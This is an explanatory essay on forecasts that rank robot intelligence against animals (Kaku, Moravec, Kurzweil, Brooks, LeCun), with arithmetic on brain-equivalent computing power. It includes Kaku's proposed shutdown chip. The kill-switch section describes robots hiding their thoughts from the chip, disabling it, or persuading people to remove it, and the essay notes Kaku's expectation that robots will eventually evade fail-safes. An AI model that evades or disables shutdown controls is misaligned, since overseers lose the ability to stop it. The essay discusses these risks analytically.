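# Forecasts of robot intelligence on an animal scale, and built-in switches to disable dangerous robots

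## The forecast and the proposed chip

Forecasts of robot intelligence on an animal scale compare robots with animals ranked by their supposed intelligence. Today's robots might count as insects, and later ones as mice, then dogs, monkeys and finally humans. The scale is appealing because people who know nothing about computers still have some idea of what a mouse can do. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out such a forecast from the speed of computers, and since 2010 the physicist Michio Kaku has been giving the public a version without the arithmetic.

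Kaku is a professor of theoretical physics at the City College of New York and a co-founder of string field theory, a branch of string theory. He makes his predictions about robots as a writer of popular books about the future, not as someone who builds robots. He also proposes that once robots become clever enough to be dangerous, people should put a chip in each robot's brain that turns it off if it starts thinking about murder.

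### What Kaku has said since 2010

On 29 September 2010 Paul Hoffman interviewed Kaku for the website Big Think and asked whether he believed in the singularity, the moment when machines would supposedly overtake human intelligence. Kaku was noncommittal. He recalled a conference where a reporter had asked leading AI researchers much the same question and got answers from 20 years to 1,000 years, with some saying never. He said the confident dates rest on Moore's law, which he gave as a doubling of computer power every 18 months. He expected physics to end that growth, because transistors would become so small that the chip would overheat and electrons would leak out. Engineers were considering several replacements for silicon chips, including optical, quantum and DNA computers, but he thought none of them was ready.

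After saying that he didn't know, he compared machine intelligence to that of animals. He said machines in 2010 were as smart as insects and would next be as smart as mice, then dogs and cats, and then monkeys, "probably by the end of the century, who knows". In the same answer he called it "definitely conceivable" that machines would be as smart as people by the end of the century, if engineers could solve the technical problems. The two statements are compatible because he expected monkey-level machines by 2100 and only declined to rule out human-level ones.

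Four years later, in an interview with Biographile (2014), a website about books, he listed the animals in the same order, added a rat and a rabbit, and gave no date more exact than "the coming decades". He also weakened his own comparison with bugs, the lowest animals on his scale, by pointing out that real bugs can hide, find food and find mates, which the robots of the day could not do. The robots he describes in the interview are mostly useful. They do dirty, dreary and dangerous jobs, read people's faces and voices, and need something like emotions to decide whom to save in an emergency.

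The version with the chip reached the newspapers in February 2018, after a user of the forum Reddit asked Kaku whether artificial intelligence would make human labour and intelligence obsolete. Rivers (2018) quoted his reply at length in *Robots will need 'chipping' to stop murderous thoughts*, a story for the British tabloid the *Daily Star*. Kaku said that robots had "the intelligence of a bug" and could "barely walk across a room", and that picking up garbage, fixing a toilet, building a house and solving a crime were all far beyond them. Over the decades they would become as smart as a mouse, then a rat, a cat, a dog and a monkey. By then, near the end of the century, they might become dangerous and even replace humans. The reply did not repeat the "who knows" of 2010.

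These words come from press accounts, which agree. RT's *Fear robots, not aliens* (2018) quotes the passage on danger and the chip in the same words, and Pursuit's *Prominent Futurist Has A Chilling Prediction About Robots* quotes it with a few transcription errors. Live Science also covered the session, mainly for Kaku's opinions about aliens.

*Powerful predictions for the future from a leading physicist*, Creighton's early 2018 interview with Kaku, gives the animal forecast in nearly identical language, so it hardly counts as a separate statement. The interview is more interesting for Kaku's concern about military drones, a danger he thought much closer than robots with superhuman intelligence, which were a hundred years off and did not worry him. He imagined a drone that was allowed to recognise a human form and kill it without asking anyone, and then a mistake or a short circuit that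 left it shooting at human forms whatever its instructions. Such a drone would be acting on a fault, not on murderous thoughts in the sense Kaku gives the phrase elsewhere.

In 2026 Kaku apparently still rated robots at insect level. The evidence is a machine-made summary of The Diary of a CEO's *World-Renowned Physicist* (2026), an interview of more than an hour and a half that the podcaster Steven Bartlett released on 21 May. Kaku's website posted a notice about it, *KAKU ON DOAC* (2026), the next day. According to the summary, he also expects AI to need several decades to become truly creative, passing through the levels of a mouse, a rabbit, a dog or cat, and a monkey on the way. Such a summary can misreport a speaker, so it deserves less trust than the 2010 transcript.

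Robots apparently cannot plan, yet AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) can follow many-step plans for hours, searching the internet, comparing options and buying things. If Kaku makes both points, his insect-level rating applies to machines with bodies, and it is unclear where he would put AI agents on the animal scale.

If robots spent sixteen of the ninety years between 2010 and 2100 at the insect level, that would not contradict the forecast, because in these interviews Kaku gives a date only for the monkey level, not for the mouse or the dog. He also offers no test for whether a robot is as smart as a mouse, so the rating depends on his own judgement each time someone asks him.

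### Why the danger is supposed to begin with the monkey

In 2010, Kaku expected trouble late in the century because of robots' ability to plan. Monkeys, he told Big Think, "can formulate their own plans", with strategies and goals of their own, and "they don't have to listen to you". A robot with the mind of a monkey could therefore want something its owner does not and work out how to get it. The 2026 summary gives a similar reason, that a machine at monkey level can think independently and may have its own agenda.

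The other reason is self-awareness. In *Today robots possess the intelligence of a beetle*, an extract from *The Future of Humanity*, Kaku discusses a public quarrel in 2017 between Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, who expected AI to make society richer, and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, who feared that it could threaten human existence. Kaku sides with Zuckerberg for the short term and with Musk for the long term. He thinks the turning point will come when robots become self-aware. Today's robots do not know that they are robots and accept whatever goals their programmers choose. A self-aware robot might set its own goals, notice that they differ from ours and act on them anyway. Kaku writes that nobody knows when robots will become self-aware, but that it may happen by the end of the century.

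Kaku defines consciousness as building a model of oneself out of feedback loops in order to reach a goal, and he measures it by the number and kind of loops. A thermostat has one loop, for temperature. A flower might have ten, for things such as water, temperature, sunlight and the direction of gravity. Both are at level zero. Reptiles, fruit flies and mosquitoes reach level one because they model their position in space, and social animals reach level two because they also model their place in a group. Only humans also model time. Kaku defines self-awareness as the ability to place oneself in a model of the future that fits one's goal. He puts the best robots at the bottom of level one, which is roughly consistent with calling them insects.

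The monkey fits much less well. In 2010 Kaku said the danger would begin at the monkey's level, because monkeys make plans. According to the book, however, animals live in the present, and what looks like planning in them, such as getting ready to hibernate, is largely instinct. A monkey would then be a social animal of level two, with no real plans and no self-awareness in Kaku's sense. A robot that matched it would lack both of the features that are supposed to make robots dangerous. The danger would begin at the human level, which he called conceivable by 2100 but did not predict.

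Perhaps he uses "monkey" loosely, for any mind a little below our own. Animal experiments are a better guide than his definition to whether real monkeys are self-aware. But the inconsistency matters in practice, because the chip needs to be ready by the time robots become dangerous.

### The chip and Asimov's Three Laws

In 2010 and again in 2018, Kaku said that if robots have murderous thoughts, we should "put a chip in their brain to shut them off". He did not explain on either occasion how the chip would recognise such a thought.

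In 2010 he named a precedent, saying that Isaac Asimov had "advocated something like that" with his Three Laws. Asimov, an American science-fiction writer, first stated them in full in his 1942 short story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with either of the others.

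Asimov's Laws only partly resemble Kaku's chip. The Laws govern how a robot chooses what to do, so a robot that works as its makers intended never sets out to murder anyone. Kaku's chip lets the robot form that intention and then cuts the power. The chip also covers less than the Laws. Kaku worries that a monkey-like robot would not listen, but his chip would do nothing about a robot that peacefully ignored its owner, whereas Asimov's Second Law addresses disobedience.

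Asimov's stories are an odd source of reassurance, because many of them are about the Laws going wrong. In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. They give the order casually, so the Second Law, which requires obedience, has only a weak effect. The robot is expensive, so its makers have strengthened the Third Law, which requires it to protect itself. It ends up circling the pool at the distance where the two Laws balance, while the engineers wait for the selenium they need to survive.

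### What the chip would have to do

A kill switch is any device or procedure that disables a machine. It can be an emergency stop, which a person triggers, or an automatic switch, which triggers itself when it detects a condition its designers have set. The red button on a factory machine is an emergency stop, built to industrial safety standards. Somebody has to be there, see that something is wrong and reach the button. The cord between a jet-ski rider's wrist and the engine is a simple automatic switch. If the rider falls off, the cord pulls free and the engine stops.

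Kaku's chip is an automatic switch. Much of its attraction is that it would work when no one was watching, but it would also have to detect the problem itself, a task that an emergency stop leaves to a person. Unlike the jet-ski cord, which responds to a tug, the chip would have to respond to a thought.

For the chip to protect people in the way Kaku hopes, it would have to meet these conditions:

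1. It must recognise danger. A robot that intends to kill someone has to look different to the chip from a robot that is merely thinking about killing, as a robot guard might while working out what an intruder will do next. If the chip is to stop Kaku's faulty drone as well, it must also recognise danger that involves no intention at all.
2. It must raise few false alarms. A false alarm is a shutdown when there was no danger, and a robot that does useful work all day gives the chip a great many chances to make that mistake.
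3. It must act in time. A murder that a robot plans for weeks leaves the chip plenty of room, but a blow from a mechanical arm may leave it a fraction of a second.
4. It must leave the robot in a safe state, meaning a condition in which the stopped machine can do no further harm. Cutting the power is enough for a robot that is standing idle. A robot that is carrying a patient down a flight of stairs needs to put the patient down first.
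5. The robot must not be able to disable it. That includes pulling the chip out, hiding its thoughts from the chip, and persuading a person to remove it.
6. People must not be able to misuse it. A thief or a hostile government might use the chip to shut down robots that are doing nothing wrong, and someone who wanted a robot to kill might keep the chip from firing.

Kaku expects robots to be able to disable the chip eventually. In the Reddit session, he asked what would happen "centuries from now", when robots can evade even the most sophisticated fail-safe system, and answered that people should merge with them. He granted that this might sound strange, and added that people in the far future, not those alive today, will decide how far to modify themselves. According to the summary of the 2026 podcast, he still favours merging, now through implants that connect the brain directly to central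 computer systems.

He forecasts that robots will become dangerous near 2100 and learn to evade their fail-safes centuries from now. On those dates, the chip is a temporary measure, but it may have to work for generations on machines that keep getting smarter.

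## Forecasts extrapolated from computing power

Kaku gives a date for robots as intelligent as a monkey but no calculation to support it. Hans Moravec, who built robots that navigate by camera and helped found the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in 1980, calculated his forecasts from computing power. From the 1970s onward, he repeatedly estimated how fast a computer would have to be to do the work of a brain. He then used the rate at which computers were getting cheaper to work out when a robot could have one that fast.

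Moravec measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a small step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the answer in memory. His method estimates when powerful enough hardware will arrive. It also gives a date for robots as clever as mice or monkeys only if the right programs follow soon after the hardware, and most of the dispute over Moravec's forecasts is about whether they will.

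### The retina calculation

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the paper-thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand it better than almost any other part of the nervous system. It also finds edges and movement in an image, a job that roboticists had already programmed computers to do, so he could compare nerve tissue with a computer directly. The calculation goes like this:

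1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports on one small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, so it makes about 10 million detections of an edge or a movement every second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Ten million detections at 100 instructions each come to a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
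3. The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The figure for the retina is based on anatomy and working programs. Extending it to the whole brain requires assuming that every cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) called this a "risky extrapolation" that would have to do until something better came along.

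Scaling by number of neurons instead of volume would have made Moravec's estimate 100 times smaller. His round numbers are 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000, which would give 1 million MIPS for the brain. He preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, but that is a good reason only if a larger neuron does proportionally more computing.

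Moravec thought chess supported his estimate, extrapolated from the retina, that the human brain is equivalent to 100 million MIPS. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers need about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The match is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured what share of the brain a grandmaster uses for chess. A three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible if Deep Blue had needed a tenth of the computing power.

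Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec granted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. The same ratio converts any animal's neuron count into MIPS. A housefly, with 100,000 neurons, comes to 100 MIPS, about the computing power of Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving test vehicle. Moravec also estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, allowing one byte for each of its roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. That is one megabyte per MIPS, much the same ratio as in the computers people were buying at the time.

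There was some evidence that faster computers make robots more capable. According to Moravec, a vision program can track a white line with 1 MIPS, follow a complex patch of grey with 10, and follow a road with 100. With 1,000 MIPS a robot gets a coarse sense of three-dimensional space, and with 10,000 it can find objects in clutter. He also attributed AI's thirty years of slow progress to a lack of computing power. Computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers kept moving to cheaper machines, so a typical AI program in 1990 still had only about 1 MIPS. Chess was an exception because computer makers lent their best machines for the publicity, and in forty years chess programs went from hopeless to world champion. This history fits his view but does not isolate the effect of hardware, because programs also improved over the same decades. Moravec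 himself credited the progress in chess to a handful of good ideas as well as ten million times more search.

Moravec needed a rate of growth to forecast a date. The computing power that a given sum buys had doubled about every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. A single AI program in 1998 had about 500 MIPS, which is 17.6 doublings short of 100 million. Computing power would reach that level in about 2016 if it doubled every year, in 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2033 if it doubled every two years. Moravec expected home computers to reach it before 2030.

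### How the numbers and dates moved

Moravec's estimate of the human brain's computing power rose a hundredfold during his career, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In the early 1970s he compared the switching operations in a brain with those in computer circuits and estimated the brain's speed at about 10¹² operations a second. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together a million of the new single-chip computers and reach that speed in about ten years. By the end of the decade no such project was in sight, so he hoped instead for a supercomputer in about twenty years.

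In the mid-1980s he first did the retina calculation, scaled it up by neuron count, and got 10¹³. He expected a $10,000 computer to reach that by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead and got 10¹⁴, but computer prices were by then falling faster, so the date hardly moved. He now expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach the new figure by about 2030.

In forecasts like this, even a large error in the estimate for the brain has a fairly small effect on the hardware date. If Moravec's estimate is ten times too low, computers need a little over three more doublings, which take between three and seven years at the rates he used.

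Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, used the estimate to set out a timetable for four generations of general-purpose robots. The first would have the brainpower of a reptile. It would follow its program and never learn, so a robot that banged its elbow while chopping beef in a cramped kitchen would keep banging it. The second would learn from reward and punishment, as a small mammal does, and would gradually start using its other hand. The third, comparable to a monkey, would rehearse the job in a simulation first and make most of its mistakes there. The fourth would add a reasoning program to the simulator and have most of the abilities of a human being. In both this forecast and Kaku's from 2010, robots begin to think ahead at the monkey stage.

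Moravec repeated the timetable with changes. His 1999 book *Robot* gave the robot generations round dates a decade apart. His *Robots*, an undated set of slides, must predate 2005, because it lists that year as a projection. The last version appeared in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* in 2008.

| Stage | 1991 | 1999 book | Undated slides | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reptile | 2000–2010 | 2010 | 2020 | by 2010 |
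| Mouse or other mammal | 2010–2020 | 2020 | 2030 | no date |
| Monkey | 2020–2030 | 2030 | no date | no date |
| Human | 2030–2040 | 2040 | by mid-century | by 2040 |

The forecast date for robots with reptile-level intelligence changed the most. It was the decade after 2000, then 2010, and in the slides 2020, with frog-level intelligence as an intermediate stage in 2015. In 2008 Moravec returned to 2010, then only two years away. The date for human-level intelligence changed much less, perhaps because it was too far off for events to contradict it.

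Moravec also raised his estimates of the computing that simpler animals need. He put a reptile at a billion computations a second, or 1,000 MIPS, in 1991, and a lizard at 5,000 MIPS in 2000 and 20,000 in 2008. The guppy went from 1,000 MIPS in 2000 to 10,000 in 2008, while the mouse stayed at 100,000 and the monkey at 5 million. The tenfold rise in his estimate for the human brain can account for the first reptile increase but not the later ones, because the human figure stayed at 100 million MIPS after 2000. The ratings are not quite consistent even within one article. In 2000 he gave a gram of rat brain about 50,000 MIPS and a "mouselike" robot 100,000, although a mouse has a smaller brain than a rat. The ratings are therefore reliable to within a factor of ten at best.

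The predicted wait for human-level hardware also did not shrink. In 2000 Moravec wrote that personal computers were a million times too weak to match a human brain and that closing the gap would take two or three decades. By 2008, according to the article in Scientific American, they were only 10,000 times too weak, but closing the gap would still take 20 or 30 years. The two forecasts are compatible if computing power had begun to double more slowly.

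### From an insect to a monkey

Moravec's method provides a check on Kaku's timetable. A cockroach has about 1 million neurons and a rhesus monkey about 6.4 billion. If every neuron takes the same amount of computing, matching the monkey's brain would take 6,400 times as much computing power as matching the cockroach's, or about 12.6 doublings. That would take about 25 years at one doubling every two years, or 19 years at the 18 months per doubling that Kaku gave for Moore's law in 2010.

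Kaku put machines at the level of insects in 2010 and predicted that they would probably reach the level of monkeys by 2100. If the 12.6 doublings of computing power from cockroach to monkey took those ninety years, each would take about seven years, several times longer than in the trend he cited. If computing power instead doubled every two years until 2100, it would double 45 times, and a robot that began with the computing power of a cockroach would end with enough for more than five billion monkeys.

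Moravec's own ratings give a wider gap but lead to the same conclusion. In 2008 he rated an insect-like robot at 10 MIPS and a monkey-like one at 5 million MIPS. That 500,000-fold increase would take about 19 doublings, or 38 years at one doubling every two years, while Kaku's ninety years would mean one doubling every 4.8 years. The gap is wider almost entirely because Moravec's figure for the insect is lower. At 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, the rhesus monkey comes to 6.4 million MIPS, close to Moravec's figure, but the cockroach comes to 1,000 MIPS, a hundred times his figure.

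Ordinary computers had surpassed insects in computing power well before Kaku's interview. A home computer had about 10,000 MIPS in 2008, nine doublings short of a monkey's computing power. At one doubling every two years, it would have reached that level in 2026.

Kaku's timetable does not follow from the hardware trend he cites, though two other assumptions could explain it. In 2010 he also said that physics would put an end to Moore's law, and if computers improve much more slowly from some point on, a robot as intelligent as a monkey could easily take until 2100. He might also think that the programs will lag far behind the machines. The date then depends on how sharp the slowdown is or how long the lag lasts, and he gave no figure for either.

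### Other estimates for the human brain

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil has published a chart much like Moravec's. It shows how many calculations a second $1,000 buys and marks where that matches the brain of an insect, a mouse, a human and all humans combined. Kurzweil estimated the human brain's speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result is 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's estimate. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a critical essay on such forecasts, Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in 2023.

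Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times Moravec's, yet he expected the hardware sooner because he assumed prices would fall faster. Their forecasts land in the same decade partly because these differences cancel out, so their agreement on the date does little to confirm it.

In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote a report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. He compared several methods of estimation, including counting signals between neurons and scaling up from the retina, as Moravec had. Many of the estimates fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point) a second. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

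Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ both lie inside that range. Its top is 10,000 times its bottom, a gap of a little over 13 doublings. At one doubling every two years, the full range implies an uncertainty of nearly 27 years about the hardware alone.

### The computer inside a robot

Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in August 2025, has a top rating of 2,070 trillion operations a second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. As of 2026, robots that carry it are plainly not twenty times as capable as people, even though its rating is twenty times Moravec's figure for a human being and twice the amount that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough.

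Part of the explanation is that Nvidia's operations differ from Moravec's instructions. Nvidia's figure is for operations on four-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen values, whereas Moravec's example of an instruction was the addition of two ten-digit numbers. The rating also counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips, and without them it falls by half. The chip reaches such speeds only when it multiplies large tables of numbers, the main work of a neural network. A program that needs each result before choosing its next step runs at far fewer than 2,070 trillion steps a second.

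Moravec had the same difficulty with Deep Blue. Its chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, but it had only about 1,000 MIPS for anything other than chess. He rated a special-purpose machine by the smallest ordinary computer that could do the same job. By that rule, Thor has no single MIPS rating. It could get a very high one for recognising objects in a camera image, since neural networks do that well with low-precision numbers, and a much lower one for other work.

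Memory is easier to compare and gives a lower estimate. Thor has 128 gigabytes (about 128,000 megabytes). At Moravec's ratio of one megabyte per MIPS, that suits a machine of 128,000 MIPS, slightly above his figure for a mouse. A human-like robot would need about 800 times as much memory.

A robot can also use computers outside its body. Around 1970 researchers at Stanford and at nearby SRI ran two early robots, the Stanford Cart and Shakey, from mainframes that sent instructions by radio, and a modern robot can use a data centre in the same way. In 1998 Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as any that would fit inside one, then copy the finished programs into the robots. A robot trained this way can know more than its own hardware could have learned.

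### Whether computing power can date intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, would reject any date derived from Moravec's figure for the brain, even if the figure were exactly right. In December 2021 he published an essay written as a series of imaginary conversations, one of them with Moravec in 1988. His main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who had also started from the brain's computing power but added the computing needed to train a neural network. Her report put the chance of "transformative AI" at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay about the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

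Yudkowsky argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. People have a graph only for the first of these. The computing power needed falls as knowledge grows, so human-level AI arrives when the available power meets the requirement, but nobody knows how to graph the requirement. He thinks Moravec's work on the retina doesn't help, because it measures the computing power evolution used, not what engineers will need.

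Yudkowsky illustrates the point with electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could first supply 20 watts to a computer, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computing power seems more reasonable only because we know less about how brains compute than about how they get energy from food.

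The imaginary Moravec replies that even an error of a factor of 1,000 would shift the forecast by only about ten years if computers keep doubling in power every year. He adds that evolution, which has no foresight, produced human intelligence with a brain's worth of computing, so engineers with the same amount should not find it terribly hard. Yudkowsky answers that, if so, supercomputers should have been better at matching the sight and agility of spiders. He also thinks that someone who truly understood intelligence could build a mind with much less computing than a brain uses, in which case Moravec's number is not even a minimum.

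Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the real Moravec had never predicted human-level AI in about 2010, as the imaginary one does. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the reading uncharitable and quoted a sentence in which Moravec expected 10¹³ operations a second from a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and from a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Christiano took the prediction to be something like "between 2010 and 2030", with a wide margin of error. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo passed on a reference to page 68 of Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, where the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" implies 2028. He then skimmed the book and found that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years. The writer Gwern added that in the 1998 paper, cheap hardware is only a precondition for the research to properly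 begin.

The critics seem to be right about the date. In 1998 Moravec wrote that in a decade the biggest supercomputers would be more than powerful enough to match a human mind, but that nobody would waste one on doing what any human can do. He was waiting for an artificial brain that cost about $1,000. He had once put his hopes in a supercomputer, but had given that up by the mid-1980s. In the comments, Yudkowsky conceded only that Moravec might have updated his argument between 1988 and 1998.

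The forecast for supercomputers was too cautious. Yudkowsky gives 2008 as the year when one reached 10¹³ operations a second, but by 2004 Moravec had described a machine at Virginia Tech that was already past that mark. It was made of 1,100 Macintosh computers and cost about six million dollars.

The objection still applies after the date is corrected, since a forecast for 2028 needs the missing line as much as a forecast for 2010 does. Carl Shulman, another researcher, answered the objection more directly in the comments. He wrote that computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour that goes into AI has grown by only a few, so a forecaster should give computing the most attention even without knowing everything else. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy was not persuaded. She wrote that a constant number of researchers still produces new algorithms every year, and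 asked whether a chatbot in the style of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale.

Another comment in the thread cites figures from computer chess that partly support each of them. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 world computer championship for about a fiftieth of what the actual winner spent on computing. With modern hardware, it could have won for well under a thousandth. By that measure, hardware contributed more than software. But the old programs gain so little from faster computers that, for practical purposes, no amount of hardware would bring them up to the standard of 2015. The figures also weaken Moravec's chess check, because the computing needed to beat a champion depends on the program.

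In the 2008 article for Scientific American, Moravec described what would count against his view. He wrote that if computing power is not enough, people will someday find particular animal or human skills that robots cannot manage even with computers as powerful as the whole brain. He saw no evidence of any such skill. Robots could hardly have provided that evidence in 2008, since he estimated that a home computer then had roughly the computing power of a guppy.

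## Expert forecasts and how they have turned out

Anyone can check the arithmetic behind Moravec's dates. Many other forecasts about robots rest on the judgement of people who have spent decades in the field, and these can only really be tested by writing them down and waiting to see if they come true. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has been doing this publicly since 2018.

### Brooks's dated list

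Brooks started graduate work in AI in 1976, led a group at MIT that began building humanoid robots in 1992, and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) starts from the observation that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after a successful demonstration. Brooks was also annoyed by hype. He recalled in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) that the press and public had come to believe that truck drivers would soon lose their jobs and that there would soon be a safe haven on Mars. He promised to score his own predictions every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95.

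Three entries on the list bear on the animal scale. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, repeats them with the wording and dates of 2018:

- An AI system "with an ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse will come no earlier than 2030. He means a system for which no day repeats another, as he says every day does for AI systems now.
- A robot that seems as intelligent, as attentive and as faithful as a dog will come no earlier than 2048. He adds that this is much harder than most people imagine, and that many of them think we are already there.
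- A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of the existence of humans in the way that a six-year-old understands them, will not come in his lifetime, which for scoring purposes ends in 2050.

None of this conflicts with Kaku's forecast that robots will reach monkey-level intelligence in about 2100. That date is much later than Moravec's hardware trend suggests, but it would not surprise Brooks.

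Brooks predicts that a dog-like robot will arrive no earlier than 2048. This is a cautious forecast, because it will be right even if nobody ever builds one. A forecaster who expected no progress at all would score well on a list of such predictions. His predictions with a latest date are riskier, and one of them proved right. In 2018 he wrote that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and would grow out of work already published. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, took that place in 2023, and the key paper dates from 2017. Brooks admits that he had no idea it would be LLMs.

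The household predictions are easier to check than the animal ones. Brooks expected no laboratory demonstration before 2026 of a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, and no affordable product before 2035. At the start of 2026 he knew of no home robot that could cope with a cluttered house and even a single step. He doesn't count small four-legged robots, which scramble over obstacles by flailing their legs, because they are unsafe around children and can do nothing useful when they get there. Brooks is assessing his own forecasts, and although he explains his reasons, someone else might count these robots.

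He had also expected that no robot before 2028 would be able to carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door, or help an old person with several tasks such as washing and getting out of bed. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in July 2026, Brooks declared himself right on both eighteen months early because he had seen no real progress in more than eight years. He takes little pleasure in being right, as he had hoped that an expected shortage of carers for old people would push governments to fund the basic research. He now thinks his dates were far too optimistic.

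### Why Brooks expects slow progress

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an essay of August 2026, Brooks argues that people confuse four processes that run at different speeds. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years, sometimes far longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can build within months. Wide adoption takes twenty years or more even for software, which costs nothing to copy, and longer for hardware. Reshaping an economy takes more than fifty years of use at scale. His main example is self-driving cars. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987. In 2026 Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars.

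A reader asked in the comments whether these cycles were getting shorter, especially with generative AI. Brooks answered that everyone in his examples had made the same mistake of thinking that this time was different. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that the reader is wrong. Brooks himself writes in the essay that once a technology works solidly in the laboratory, major improvements can arrive every six months or so. The disagreement is then about whether robots that work with their hands have reached that point.

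Children of three or four can walk through a strange house, climb its stairs and open a door with a handle they have never seen before. The humanoid robots that dance and somersault in videos do so on hard floors, after training for exactly those moves. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that the companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing, because their training leaves out forces and inertia and treats the robot as a character in a video game. A robot that helps a frail person out of bed has to sense and control how hard it pulls. No robot can yet do that well enough to be safe, and he thinks more data will not supply the missing hardware.

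Ken Goldberg, another roboticist, has a related doubt about learning from video. In an interview with Berkeley's news site, quoted by Scientific American, he said that pictures of people doing things don't show their detailed motions, and that getting from two dimensions to three is very hard.

Brooks reports that robots' suction grippers have become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles since 2018, while jointed hands have improved very slowly. Suction suits a robot that has learned from images alone, because the soft cup adapts to the object's shape and the vacuum holds it. Brooks expects dexterous hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040, with "I hope!" after the later date. In 2025 he also predicted that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

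His current company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial reason to doubt humanoids. He also has more experience than most of his opponents with what happens to robots after the demonstration, since one of his companies has sold 55 million home cleaning robots.

### LeCun's cats and rats

Yann LeCun uses animals to argue that AI is further behind than it looks. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on neural networks, and was chief AI scientist at Meta until he left in 2025 to found AMI Labs. In a February 2023 post, reproduced in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), he wrote that AI would have to reach the level of cats and dogs before it reached the human level, and that it was nowhere near. He has repeated the comparison many times, sometimes with different animals. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as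 link to smarter AI*, he says that researchers cannot reproduce the intelligence of a cat or a rat, and that any house cat can plan very complex actions.

LeCun's view was much the same in the summer of 2026, when he told the BBC that no robot yet understands the physical world nearly as well as a rat does. SigmaLive's *The future of AI* reprints the interview, and The Daily Observer's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2026) reported it on 4 July. A few days later, at a conference in Paris, he said that machines cannot do what a ten-year-old or even a cat can do, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* recounts that he cited the lack of domestic robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere as evidence.

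LeCun is talking only about understanding the physical world. He grants that LLMs are extremely good at coding and mathematics, which no rat can do. Kaku's comparison requires a single scale of intelligence on which each animal has one place, but LeCun's examples suggest that a machine can be far above a person in one skill and below a rat in another.

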